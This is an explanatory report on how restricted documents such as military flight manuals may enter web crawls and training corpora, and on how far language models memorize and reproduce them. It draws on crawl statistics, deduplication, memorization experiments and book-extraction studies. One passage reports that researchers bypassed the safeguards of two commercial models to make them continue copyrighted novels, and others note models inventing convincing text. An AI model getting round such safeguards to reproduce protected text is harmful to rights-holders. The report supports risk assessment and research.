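Common Crawl released 2.17 billion pages in its September 2026 crawl, about 397 terabytes of uncompressed content, and almost the same number in October. The crawler picks addresses from a database, which held about 25 billion of them in August 2023, according to Baack. It ranks websites mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links:

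*centrality of a site = sum of 1/d over all other sites*

Here *d* is the fewest links needed to get from the other site to this one. A site that links directly adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds 1/2. The crawler takes more pages from sites with higher scores, and it gives extra points to pages it has not fetched recently. It never copies a large site completely, and it skips pages that the owner has closed to it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers.

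A manual on a popular, heavily linked forum therefore has a better chance of entering the crawl than the same manual on an obscure hobbyist site. Text quality makes little difference. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared Common Crawl's coverage of 5.7 million sites with the share of good training text on each and found almost no correlation. It estimates that every crawl it examined missed tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses were already in Common Crawl's database.

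Common Crawl can also miss a post because of when it was online. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives the dates of that crawl as August 7 to 20. A post that went up on August 21 and came down before the next crawl began would be in neither crawl. About a third of the pages in the August crawl had addresses that the crawler had never visited before, so new threads do get in, but the crawler must first discover them. The earlier estimate of 1 in 4,300 for a post that lasts ten minutes is therefore probably too high for Common Crawl. AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may follow quite different schedules.

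Common Crawl's crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, according to its post on measuring coverage (Common Crawl, 2026). A manual that has stayed at one address for ten years could therefore be in several old crawls but missing from the latest. Developers usually combine many crawls, so searching a single month's crawl would be a poor way to find out what they have collected.

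Nobody knows what share of the web Common Crawl covers. Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list in *CC as % of the web?*, and another member answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Common Crawl's director told Baack that the web is practically infinite, so there is no total from which to calculate a share.

### From a crawled page to training text

Developers discard most of what the crawler collects. The details vary between corpora, but developers usually extract the text, filter it by language and quality, and remove duplicates.

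Text extraction keeps a page's main text and removes its code, menus and other clutter. It preserves instructions typed or pasted into a forum post well, but not most photographed or scanned pages.

A language filter then sorts or discards documents. An English-only corpus would exclude the French Leclerc manual but keep an English argument about it.

The simplest quality filters are hand-written rules about a document's length and its shares of symbols and very common words such as "the". A manual's prose instructions for starting an engine should pass, but a parts list or a table of performance figures may well fail, although it could be the most sensitive part of the manual.

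Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores how useful each document looks for training. Whether a manual is kept depends on the scoring criteria. *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a corpus that the AI company Hugging Face built from crawled PDFs, includes several scoring guides. One gives instruction manuals four points out of five. Another favors material suited to schoolchildren and gives lower scores for advanced concepts, so a fighter jet's flight manual would probably score badly.

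None of these filters specifically targets restricted documents. Baack found that the filters used to make popular versions of Common Crawl mostly targeted pornography and leftover menu text, and let through many other kinds of problematic content. A developer can choose to add a separate filter for hazardous subjects.

The last step, removing duplicates, matters because models memorize repeated text more readily. Hugging Face first deleted exact copies, which cut its PDF collection by about half. It then looked for near copies by reducing each document to 320 short codes, in 32 groups of ten. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their distinct word sequences, each code matches with probability *s*, and the program flags the pair when all ten codes in any group match:

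*chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s¹⁰)³²*

The chance that deduplication matches two documents is nearly 100 percent if they share 90 percent of their sequences, 84 percent if they share three-quarters, and 3 percent if they share half. Deduplication would reduce identical copies of a manual on twenty websites to one. Two scans with different recognition errors might both survive, because one misread word changes every sequence that contains it. A single page quoted on a forum would also survive alongside the full manual, because it contains so little of the manual's text.

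### PDFs

Long manuals usually circulate as PDFs, and until recently most open training corpora left PDFs out. They make up only about 0.6 percent of the files in Common Crawl. They are also awkward to process, because a PDF is a set of drawing commands that place each character on the page, whereas a web page labels its headings and paragraphs.

Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first 1 MiB (about a million bytes) of any file. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, whose complete files other researchers had later downloaded. The limit had cut off 23 percent of the PDFs, but those contained 63 percent of all the text. Foppiano ran two common extraction programs on the fragments. One recovered 11.4 percent of the text and the other 1.4 percent, because a PDF cut short often can't be opened, or opens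 with its pages blank. Common Crawl has since raised the limit to 5 MiB. On the same files, the higher limit would still cut off documents containing 30 percent of the text.

A long illustrated manual is likely to exceed the limit, so the archive may record that the crawler reached it but contain almost none of its readable text.

FinePDFs gets around both problems. Hugging Face released the corpus in September 2025, according to InfoQ. The team took the PDFs that were complete in Common Crawl and tried to download another 303 million, which were cut off or appeared to be, from their original addresses. It got a response for 162 million, of which 137 million passed a check that they were PDFs. A classifier picked out documents that seemed to be scans, and the team ran text recognition on those. The finished corpus has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes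 a language model trained partly on the corpus's Italian documents.

The main version is only lightly filtered for quality, mainly to remove English spam, so an ordinary technical manual would probably stay in. Hugging Face lists manuals, along with reports and government papers, among the typical contents of PDFs. A stricter edition keeps only the top tenth of documents on the school-oriented score, and a manual is much less likely to be included in it.

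One cleaning step could delete some of the official markings that people search for. To remove headers, footers and watermarks, the program compares the top and bottom lines of each page and deletes the longest recurring pattern, which could be a restriction banner printed on every page. The distribution statement on the cover should survive because it appears only once, but the rest of the manual could enter the corpus with no sign that it was restricted. The privacy step removes email and IP addresses, and no step in the published pipeline checks for official markings.

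### The scan for working passwords and keys

The clearest evidence that crawls pick up secrets comes from Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports the company's scan of the whole December 2024 crawl, which contained 2.67 billion pages from 47.5 million hosts. The company's program looked for strings that resembled passwords or API keys (codes that let one program use another company's service), then checked with the relevant service whether each one worked.

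The scan found 11,908 working credentials of 219 types on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. About 63 percent of the credentials appeared on more than one page. One key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon notes that some software firms reuse one key on many clients' sites, which helps explain the repetition. The company excluded strings that looked like credentials but failed the check, which were far more numerous.

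The evidence doesn't fully support the title. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has trained models on Common Crawl, but Truffle Security scanned the raw archive and had no access to any company's finished corpus. Many of the keys were in the code behind web pages, which text extraction largely strips out, so the number that reached a model's training data is probably much smaller than 11,908. The scan also doesn't show what share of exposed credentials a crawl picks up, because nobody knows how many were on the web that month.

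Scanning for credentials shows that searching an entire crawl is practical, at least when the target is easy to recognize. A credential has a known format, and a computer can test it in seconds by trying to log in. Restricted documents are harder to identify because their markings are unreliable and no automatic test can confirm that a restriction is real and still in force. Training a classifier to recognize them is also difficult. *DISC*, by Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, points out that researchers can't easily obtain or share classified examples, and that openly available data is scarce.

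No published study appears to have counted the restricted documents in Common Crawl or in any corpus made from it. An agency that has the originals may be able to make such a count by comparing them with a crawl, using the near-duplicate method that corpus builders use, without relying on markings. This would find only documents the agency already knew about, but it would give the first measured figure for the share of them that was crawled.

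Credentials are also much easier to make harmless than flight manuals, because services can cancel them. Truffle Security worked with the affected services to cancel several thousand keys, which made the archived copies useless.

### What deleting a document achieves

Deleting a page at its source leaves any crawled copy in place, and asking Common Crawl to remove the copy may not achieve much either. On November 4, 2025, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic on what happened when news publishers made such requests. According to PPC Land, he found many New York Times articles still in the archive, although the newspaper had asked for their removal in July 2023. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told a group representing Danish publishers that about half of its members' content had been removed. Reisner found large amounts of the members' content still in the archive,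 and none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016.

He also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website wrongly reported "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains in crawls that contained their pages. At least one publisher had relied on the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied that the organization had lied to publishers and said that it complied with removal requests made in good faith. But he wrote that staff cannot edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, they leave the addresses publishers want removed out of later crawls and block access to them through the public tools. He added that the search tool was never meant to confirm removal. His account supports Reisner's main technical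 finding that the old files remain unchanged.

The dispute continued in June 2026, when a trade body for US digital publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

These cases concern copyright, but the archive files work the same way for any content. If the crawler copied a restricted page before it was deleted, the page is most likely still in that month's files and in any corpus developers have since built from them. An agency that sees "no captures" in the public search tool cannot safely conclude that the page is gone.

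Deleting a large PDF from its website can still help after a crawl, because the archive may have only an unreadable fragment. Hugging Face had to download such files again from their original addresses and failed to retrieve nearly half of them. The failure rate was higher for older crawls, which had more dead links.

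## The Hubble experiment on how often a text must appear to be memorized

A manual that gets through crawling and cleaning is one document among hundreds of millions, and a model can reproduce few of them. Whether it can reproduce a particular text seems to depend heavily on how many copies the corpus contains. This is hard to study in an ordinary corpus because texts that are copied often also tend to be unusual in other ways, such as being simple or easy to predict. The Hubble team avoided this problem by inserting texts into a corpus and choosing at random how many copies of each to add.

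### How researchers test for memorization

The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, from the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The program picks the most probable token at each step, so a given passage either always passes or always fails. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, this kind of test is standard in research and in the reports developers publish with new models.

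A single wrong token can make a passage fail a memorization test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage from the training data of Pythia, an open model with 12 billion weights. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row but second for the 37th. Because the program always picked the top-ranked token, it took a wrong one there and never returned to the original text. If it had picked tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, it would have reproduced the whole continuation 16.2 percent of the time.

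Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will output a particular 50-token passage by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, without generating any text. If each token has a probability of 99 percent, the whole passage has a probability of about 60 percent, but if each has 90 percent, the passage's probability is only about 0.5 percent.

When one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

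*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For the Pythia passage, *p* is 0.162, so the chance of at least one success is 65 percent in six attempts and 95 percent in 17. If *p* were 0.001, reaching 95 percent would take about 3,000 attempts.

Allowing many attempts raises the measured memorization rates considerably. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails in Pythia's training data. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3 percent of them in the standard test and 9 percent with unlimited attempts. The rates for the 12-billion model were 3.1 and 16.1 percent. But many attempts are most useful to someone who can recognize the right answer. A person can check a phone number by calling it, but would find it much harder to tell which of 3,000 versions of a manual page is genuine without having the manual.

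Some memorized passages would take too many attempts to extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found passages that a model would output with a probability of only around 10⁻²¹, which was still too high to explain without memorization. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting such a passage would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore call a text "extractably memorized" only if someone could realistically make the model output it and there is good evidence that the model memorized it.

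### How the team built the models

*Hubble*, which Johnny Wei and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes eight main models. They have 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of size and token count, the team trained one standard model and another on the same corpus with extra texts inserted. The corpus was a filtered version of Common Crawl whose makers had already removed duplicates.

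The inserted texts included 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chats and exam questions. The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer different counts. To keep these counts accurate, the team searched the original corpus for text that matched the longer insertions and removed 7,540 documents. Together, the insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

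### How many copies it took

The team measured, among other things, how well a model predicted an inserted text compared with texts it had never seen. The table covers the models trained on 500 billion tokens and gives the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text was more predictable than a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 50 percent is no better than chance. The book passages come from little-read books.

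| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1 billion weights | 52% | 50% | 55% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Book passages, 8 billion weights | 54% | 56% | 73% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Biographies, 1 billion weights | 51% | 56% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| Biographies, 8 billion weights | 54% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy had almost no measurable effect. The score for one copy was 54 percent, which could be chance, because the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored between 49 and 55 percent on the same comparisons without having seen any of the book passages. With 64 copies, the larger model had clearly learned something from nearly every text.

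This measure detects a trace of a text, which requires much less memorization than reproducing it. To test exact reproduction of the book and Wikipedia passages, the team gave the models 50 tokens and checked the next 100. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably more predictable, but exact reproduction only started to increase at 16 copies.

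Results for the biographies depended heavily on how much of the text the team supplied. Each biography listed details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long identification code. When the team supplied the rest of the biography, or everything before the missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus was right almost every time after 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the team gave only the person's name. The models could produce the identification code when given the full text before it, but not from the name alone. If the same is true of manuals, a model could memorize a figure from a page, but only someone who already had most of that page could extract it.

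Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found a similar threshold with much longer texts. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, including book segments of 8,192 tokens that they repeated up to 128 times, with 500 segments at each number of copies. They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of a segment and checked how far they continued it without an error. No model reproduced the next 50 tokens of a segment it had seen fewer than eight times. At eight copies, the largest model reproduced them for two segments. At 32 copies, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 words, of 46 segments without an error, and at 128 copies it did so for 248, or about half.

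At 128 copies, the 3-billion-parameter model managed 8,000 tokens for only three segments, and the 1-billion-parameter model for none. Model size therefore matters a lot once a text appears often enough.

### Corpus size and timing

On nearly all the tests, adding copies of a text increased memorization less in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. The team calls this dilution, and *Hubble* concludes that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. If this were exactly right, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as 480 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. But the team tested only two corpus sizes, and Llama 3's corpus is 30 times the size of the larger one.

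Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. The team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted texts appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained with the same copies spread over the whole run. Measured during training, memorization rose while the copies kept coming, peaked after the last one, and then faded.

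*Hubble* therefore recommends placing sensitive data early in training. This would help little with leaked manuals, because a developer who knew which documents were restricted could leave them out. A manual's age doesn't protect it from being memorized either, because developers don't have to train on documents in the order they appeared online.

### Copies that are not identical

The Hubble team inserted its copies after deduplication, so all 256 stayed in the corpus. In an ordinary corpus, deduplication would remove most identical copies of a manual, leaving mainly copies that differ from one another.

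These altered copies still contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers replaced four tokens in each of ten copies of every test sequence. The score on a test for whether the model had seen the original, measured on the same scale as the table above, fell only from 90 to 87 percent. With the replacements spread evenly, the copies would also have escaped a deduplication program that removes any repeated run of 50 tokens. Real copies of a document differ in similar ways. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a faster way to find near-duplicates, lists edits, formatting changes, reordering and added boilerplate as differences that exact-matching methods can miss.

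The Hubble team trained another 8-billion-parameter model on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When given all of a biography except one detail, it chose the right answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the model trained on exact copies. When given only a name, however, it did better than the other model if there were many versions of the text. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models learned invented facts better from varied documents than from terse lists of the same facts. But a Hubble model trained on paraphrased exam questions did no better than guessing on the originals.

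If players restate a figure from a manual in dozens of forum arguments, a model might therefore learn the figure without being able to recite a sentence of the manual. Deduplication would not prevent this, because the posts share little wording.

### Where the passage starts

Xu and colleagues got their long recitations by prompting with the beginning of a training segment. When the prompt started slightly later in the segment, verbatim reproduction dropped sharply. Longer prompts reduced this drop but never eliminated it.

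In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) tested passages from random points in book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. In 3,279 of about 337,000 cases, or roughly 1 percent, their 3-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing the next 32 tokens. The model did significantly better when prompted with the start of an excerpt.

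A test that starts in the middle of a document can therefore miss text that the model has memorized. The relevant starting point is that of the training sequence, which may not be the start of the manual. If someone posts page 212 by itself, that page may come at the start of a training sequence and be easier to recover than page 1 of the full manual. But developers often join short documents into longer sequences, as the Hubble team did, so the page could also end up in the middle of one.

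### Matches that do not show memorization

A model can sometimes produce a passage correctly because the wording is predictable. To measure how often this happens, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, and 5,000 comparable passages from after its training cutoff. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.5 percent of the training passages. The later passages suggested that predictability alone would produce a rate of 1.8 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be explained by predictability. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent for the training passages and 0.04 percent for the later ones, and the 0.04 percent came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

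Manuals contain a lot of stock phrasing, such as standard warnings, so short matches may be even less reliable for them than for Wikipedia. A proper comparison would need similar manuals that the model could not have seen. Few researchers could legally obtain such a set of restricted documents.

The prompt can also supply the answer. If a user pastes in a page and the model repeats it, the model is only copying. Cooper and colleagues found a less obvious version of this problem in a method that searches for a short prompt to trigger a chosen sentence. The method succeeded with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026. The model could not have memorized Brunson's remark, because its training had ended long before he made it.

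Even a long exact match may not come from the document in question. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) makes this point, and Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated its experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*. Their model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word, although none appeared verbatim in its training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the original experiment did not account for near-duplicates, and that a model trained on near-duplicates has effectively been trained on the text, so completing it is still memorization.

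If a model recites 50 distinctive tokens from a leaked manual, it almost certainly saw that wording or something very close to it in training. But the source could be a later edition, a public manual for a civilian version, or a brochure that used the same paragraph. To show that the restricted document itself was in the training data, an investigator would need to search that data or get the model to recite wording that appears in no other document.

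### Whether a few copies pose a risk

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers worry too much about models reciting their pretraining data. They say text that appears fewer than four times has been shown to pose no significant privacy, security or copyright risk. They point out that developers train on vast and varied corpora, usually passing through them only a few times. They consider fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) more dangerous. By that reasoning, a contractor that fine-tuned a model on its own manuals would run a greater risk than a developer whose crawler picked up one of them.

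The experiments mostly suggest that models memorize little exact text from passages that appear only a few times in the training data. Memorization was close to undetectable for Hubble's book passages that appeared once, and Xu and colleagues got no exact 50-token continuations of text that appeared fewer than eight times. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that repeating exam questions four times in the training data raised their model's score on them by only about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for 144 repetitions.

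Four copies may still not be a safe limit. The Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on some exam questions that appeared just once in their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that models memorize strings of rare tokens most easily, which might apply to some part numbers and codes in a manual. Also, if 500 texts produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or up to about 60 exceptions among 10,000 documents with a single copy each.

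The biggest uncertainty is the size of commercial models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, allowing for repeated attempts, 1.2 percent of passages from *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted word for word from the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, 2.5 percent from the one with 13 billion and 20.9 percent from the one with 70 billion. The training data probably contains many copies of such a famous novel, so these results do not show whether a model with 70 billion weights would memorize a text that appeared only once in its training data. They do suggest that results from models with 8 billion weights or fewer could badly understate the risk in larger models for texts with many copies.

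A larger corpus raises the number of copies needed for memorization, while a larger model lowers it. In the Hubble table, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same on book passages after 16 copies as the 1-billion-parameter model did after 64, so making the model eight times larger cut the number of copies needed to about a quarter. If this pattern continued up to a model with 512 billion parameters, which is 64 times larger again, the number would fall by a factor of 16. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would raise the number by a factor of 30, if dilution were exactly proportional to corpus size. Together, these effects mean that a text would need about twice as many copies as in Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a huge corpus does not necessarily prevent a huge model from memorizing repeated texts. This estimate is very rough, because it extends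 one comparison of model sizes far beyond the tested range and assumes a rule for dilution that nobody has confirmed at this scale.

### Two hypothetical manuals

No one has run these experiments on restricted documents, so applying them to manuals is inference.

Suppose a player posts a manual on a forum once and moderators delete it the next day. If a crawler copied it in time and the text survived cleaning, the corpus would contain one copy. A model trained on that corpus would probably be unable to recite any of it. The main exception is reposting, since each reader who saved the file could put another copy online. Training on the corpus four times would also expose the model to the manual four times, but that is still fewer exposures than it took for models to start reproducing exact text in these experiments. Replies that discuss the manual's contents may stay up after the deletion,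 and a model is more likely to learn something from those than from the manual.

Suppose another manual has been on 40 websites for ten years. If every site has the same file, deduplication might leave only one copy, and the manual would be about as likely to be memorized as the first. If the sites have different scans, retyped sections and excerpts, perhaps 15 or 20 versions would remain. The 8-billion-parameter models began to reproduce text exactly at about that number of copies, so a model might reproduce some passages but probably not the whole manual. A developer who removes duplicates within each monthly crawl, but not between crawls, could also end up with many more copies of a page that never changed.

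The number of copies can also vary between passages of the same manual. People may have quoted one table on dozens of forums, while the appendix appears only in complete scans. A model would then be most likely to memorize the table, which may also be the part that people most wanted to restrict. To estimate the risk for a real manual, an investigator would need to count the surviving copies of each passage in a developer's finished corpus.

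## Books reproduced by open-weight and commercial models

Researchers trained the models in those experiments for the purpose, and none had more than 8 billion weights. Evidence about the larger models that the public uses comes mainly from novels. Two of these models have reproduced a whole novel almost word for word, although most attempts with most books recovered little.

### Llama 3.1 70B

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. It calculated the probability of extracting 50-token passages throughout each book, and counted a passage as extractable if that probability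 was at least 0.1 percent per attempt.

The average rates were low. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, could reproduce about 0.6 percent of a random sample of Books3 passages. But the rates varied widely between books. Extractable passages covered about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 2 percent of the text in most of the 200 books. When the team raised the threshold to a probability of 1 percent, the model could still reproduce 91 percent of *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

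Models also differed in how much of the same book they could reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn titles. Two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce 4 and 6 percent.

These figures describe short passages, each starting from the book's real text. The team then tested whether the model could produce a whole book by itself. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The team calls this an extreme case, not representative of most books it tested.

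### Four commercial models

The Llama result did not show whether anyone could extract a book from a commercial system with safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only a sentence or two from the start of a book, so any further text had to come from the model.

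Such long outputs rarely match a book exactly, so the researchers measured near-verbatim recall. A program lines up the output with the book and finds stretches of identical words. It joins neighboring stretches if only a few words separate them, then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, because short matches can be coincidence. The score is what remains as a share of the book:

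*near-verbatim recall = matching words in the long passages ÷ words in the whole book*

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
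| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would continue the book, but the other two models complied when asked. The scores cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them and each score comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. A more persistent attempt, which also supplied more of the book's text, recovered more from GPT-4.1, so its score of 4.0 percent reflects both its safeguards and how much of the book it memorized.

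Most of the experiments recovered far less than these. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and near-verbatim recall was usually 10 percent or lower. They had chosen mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so recall for a random selection would probably have been even lower. Typically a model reproduced part of the first chapter and then diverged from the real text. None of the four models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception to the low recall, scoring at least 94 percent on four books, two of them out of copyright.

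A low score can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent came to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, came to about 3,700. That is a small part of a novel, but the most sensitive section of a manual might be no longer.

These were 2025 models, and their developers have since released newer ones with different training data and safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025, and their method still worked on some of the systems on December 9. The percentages therefore show what was possible with large commercial models that year, and a current model would need its own test.

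### What exact matching misses

Even when it allows for many attempts, an exact-match test ignores versions that differ from the original by a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, published in March 2026, measures how much this matters. It adds up the probabilities of all the versions that are close enough to the original:

*near-verbatim risk = sum of the probabilities of every version within five token edits*

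An older Llama model had a 14.3 percent chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. It had a 14.8 percent chance of producing one slightly different version of the passage and a 6.7 percent chance of producing another. The chance of getting any of the three was therefore 35.8 percent.

Estimating this sum by running the model repeatedly could take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead counted only the most probable versions, which gives a minimum figure for the risk and takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights, the looser standard raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. The rate stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so lucky guesses do not explain the increase.

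Exact matching missed more passages in larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, the looser standard added 76 passages for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and 1,606 for the one with 70 billion. The method used to generate text could not have produced the exact wording of 1,289 of those 1,606. Many of the differences from the book were in spelling or punctuation, such as a space after a dash, possibly because the model had learned from several editions.

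### How far this applies to technical manuals

None of these experiments used restricted documents. Famous novels are a poor comparison for most restricted documents because so many copies of the novels are online. The obscure books in the sample are a closer comparison for a manual that a few hobbyist sites host, and Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost nothing of most of those books.

Models can learn widely quoted parts of a book from other sources. Seven large models from four developers had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both passages contain famous lines that many websites repeat, so some of the models may have memorized them without training on the whole novel. A model could memorize a much-quoted table from a manual in the same way.

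Stock phrasing, which is common in manuals, also produced misleading matches in tests on books. The Llama tests included books published after the model's training data ended. The model could reproduce their copyright notices, which are nearly the same in every book, and some popular quotations, but none of the books' own text.

Errors matter more in tables and part numbers than in prose. If a model reproduces a 200-word page with five wrong figures scattered through it, near-verbatim recall could be 97.5 percent, even though the page might be useless or dangerous to anyone who relied on it. Copyright researchers prefer this looser measure because a near match to a novel is almost as good as an exact one, but an exact-match test is more informative for a table of settings. A model trained on several revisions of a manual might also give a figure from an outdated one.

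Tables could also cause near-verbatim recall to understate memorization, because it counts only text in the original order. If a PDF converter read a table down its columns, and the tester's copy runs across its rows, the score could miss figures that the model had memorized perfectly. These methods mostly can't measure memorization of diagrams, because a text-only model can learn a drawing's labels and caption but not the drawing itself.

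Models also invent convincing text where they can't recall the original. In the *Game of Thrones* test, GPT-4.1 wrote pages with the right characters and a plausible plot, but its near-verbatim recall was zero. A reader with the novel could see that at once, but someone who asked a model for a manual they had never seen would have no easy way to tell a memorized page from an invented one.

### Whether extraction helps someone without the document

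Testers usually already have the text they are trying to extract, which raises the question of what extraction offers someone who doesn't. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* largely acknowledges this limitation of its main test. To recover a book with that method, a person would need at least half of it to use as openings, and some passages could take a thousand attempts. The researchers add that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

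The amount of text that testers supply also affects how much a model reproduces. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* when given openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 percent when given 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Much of what a model has memorized may therefore be available only to people who already have a good part of the document.

But a short opening is sometimes enough. Llama 3.1 70B produced the whole of *Harry Potter* from a few words, and three commercial models produced most of it from a sentence or two. In a German court case over song lyrics, the questioners supplied only the titles. The objection therefore fails for texts that a model has memorized thoroughly, though it holds for the much larger number that a model has memorized in fragments.

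If every website deleted a manual, a model that had memorized it would still contain it. A company can withdraw a commercial model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application by the end of November 2025. But nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025, nearly a year after its release.

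The documents that models memorize best are those with the most copies, which are also the hardest to remove from the web. Someone who wants such a document can usually download it. A model would matter most as a source for a manual that was once on many sites and later disappeared from nearly all of them. That could happen after a determined takedown campaign, but few of the known leaks fit this description.

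The objection is also weaker when the document's owner runs the test. An agency can use its own computers to measure how much of its manual an open-weight model has memorized, without showing the text to anyone. Testing a commercial model is more awkward because the agency would have to send part of a restricted document to the company that runs the model.

### The German ruling that weights can contain a copy

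Copyright courts have had to decide whether a model contains the texts it has memorized. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German music licensing society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled on November 11, 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of the lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

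Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on the songs. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it gave recognizable versions. OpenAI argued that users could provoke such outputs, and showed that a 13-part riddle could make the chatbot assemble lines from two of the songs. The court found that GEMA's questions were nothing like the riddle, and that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance.

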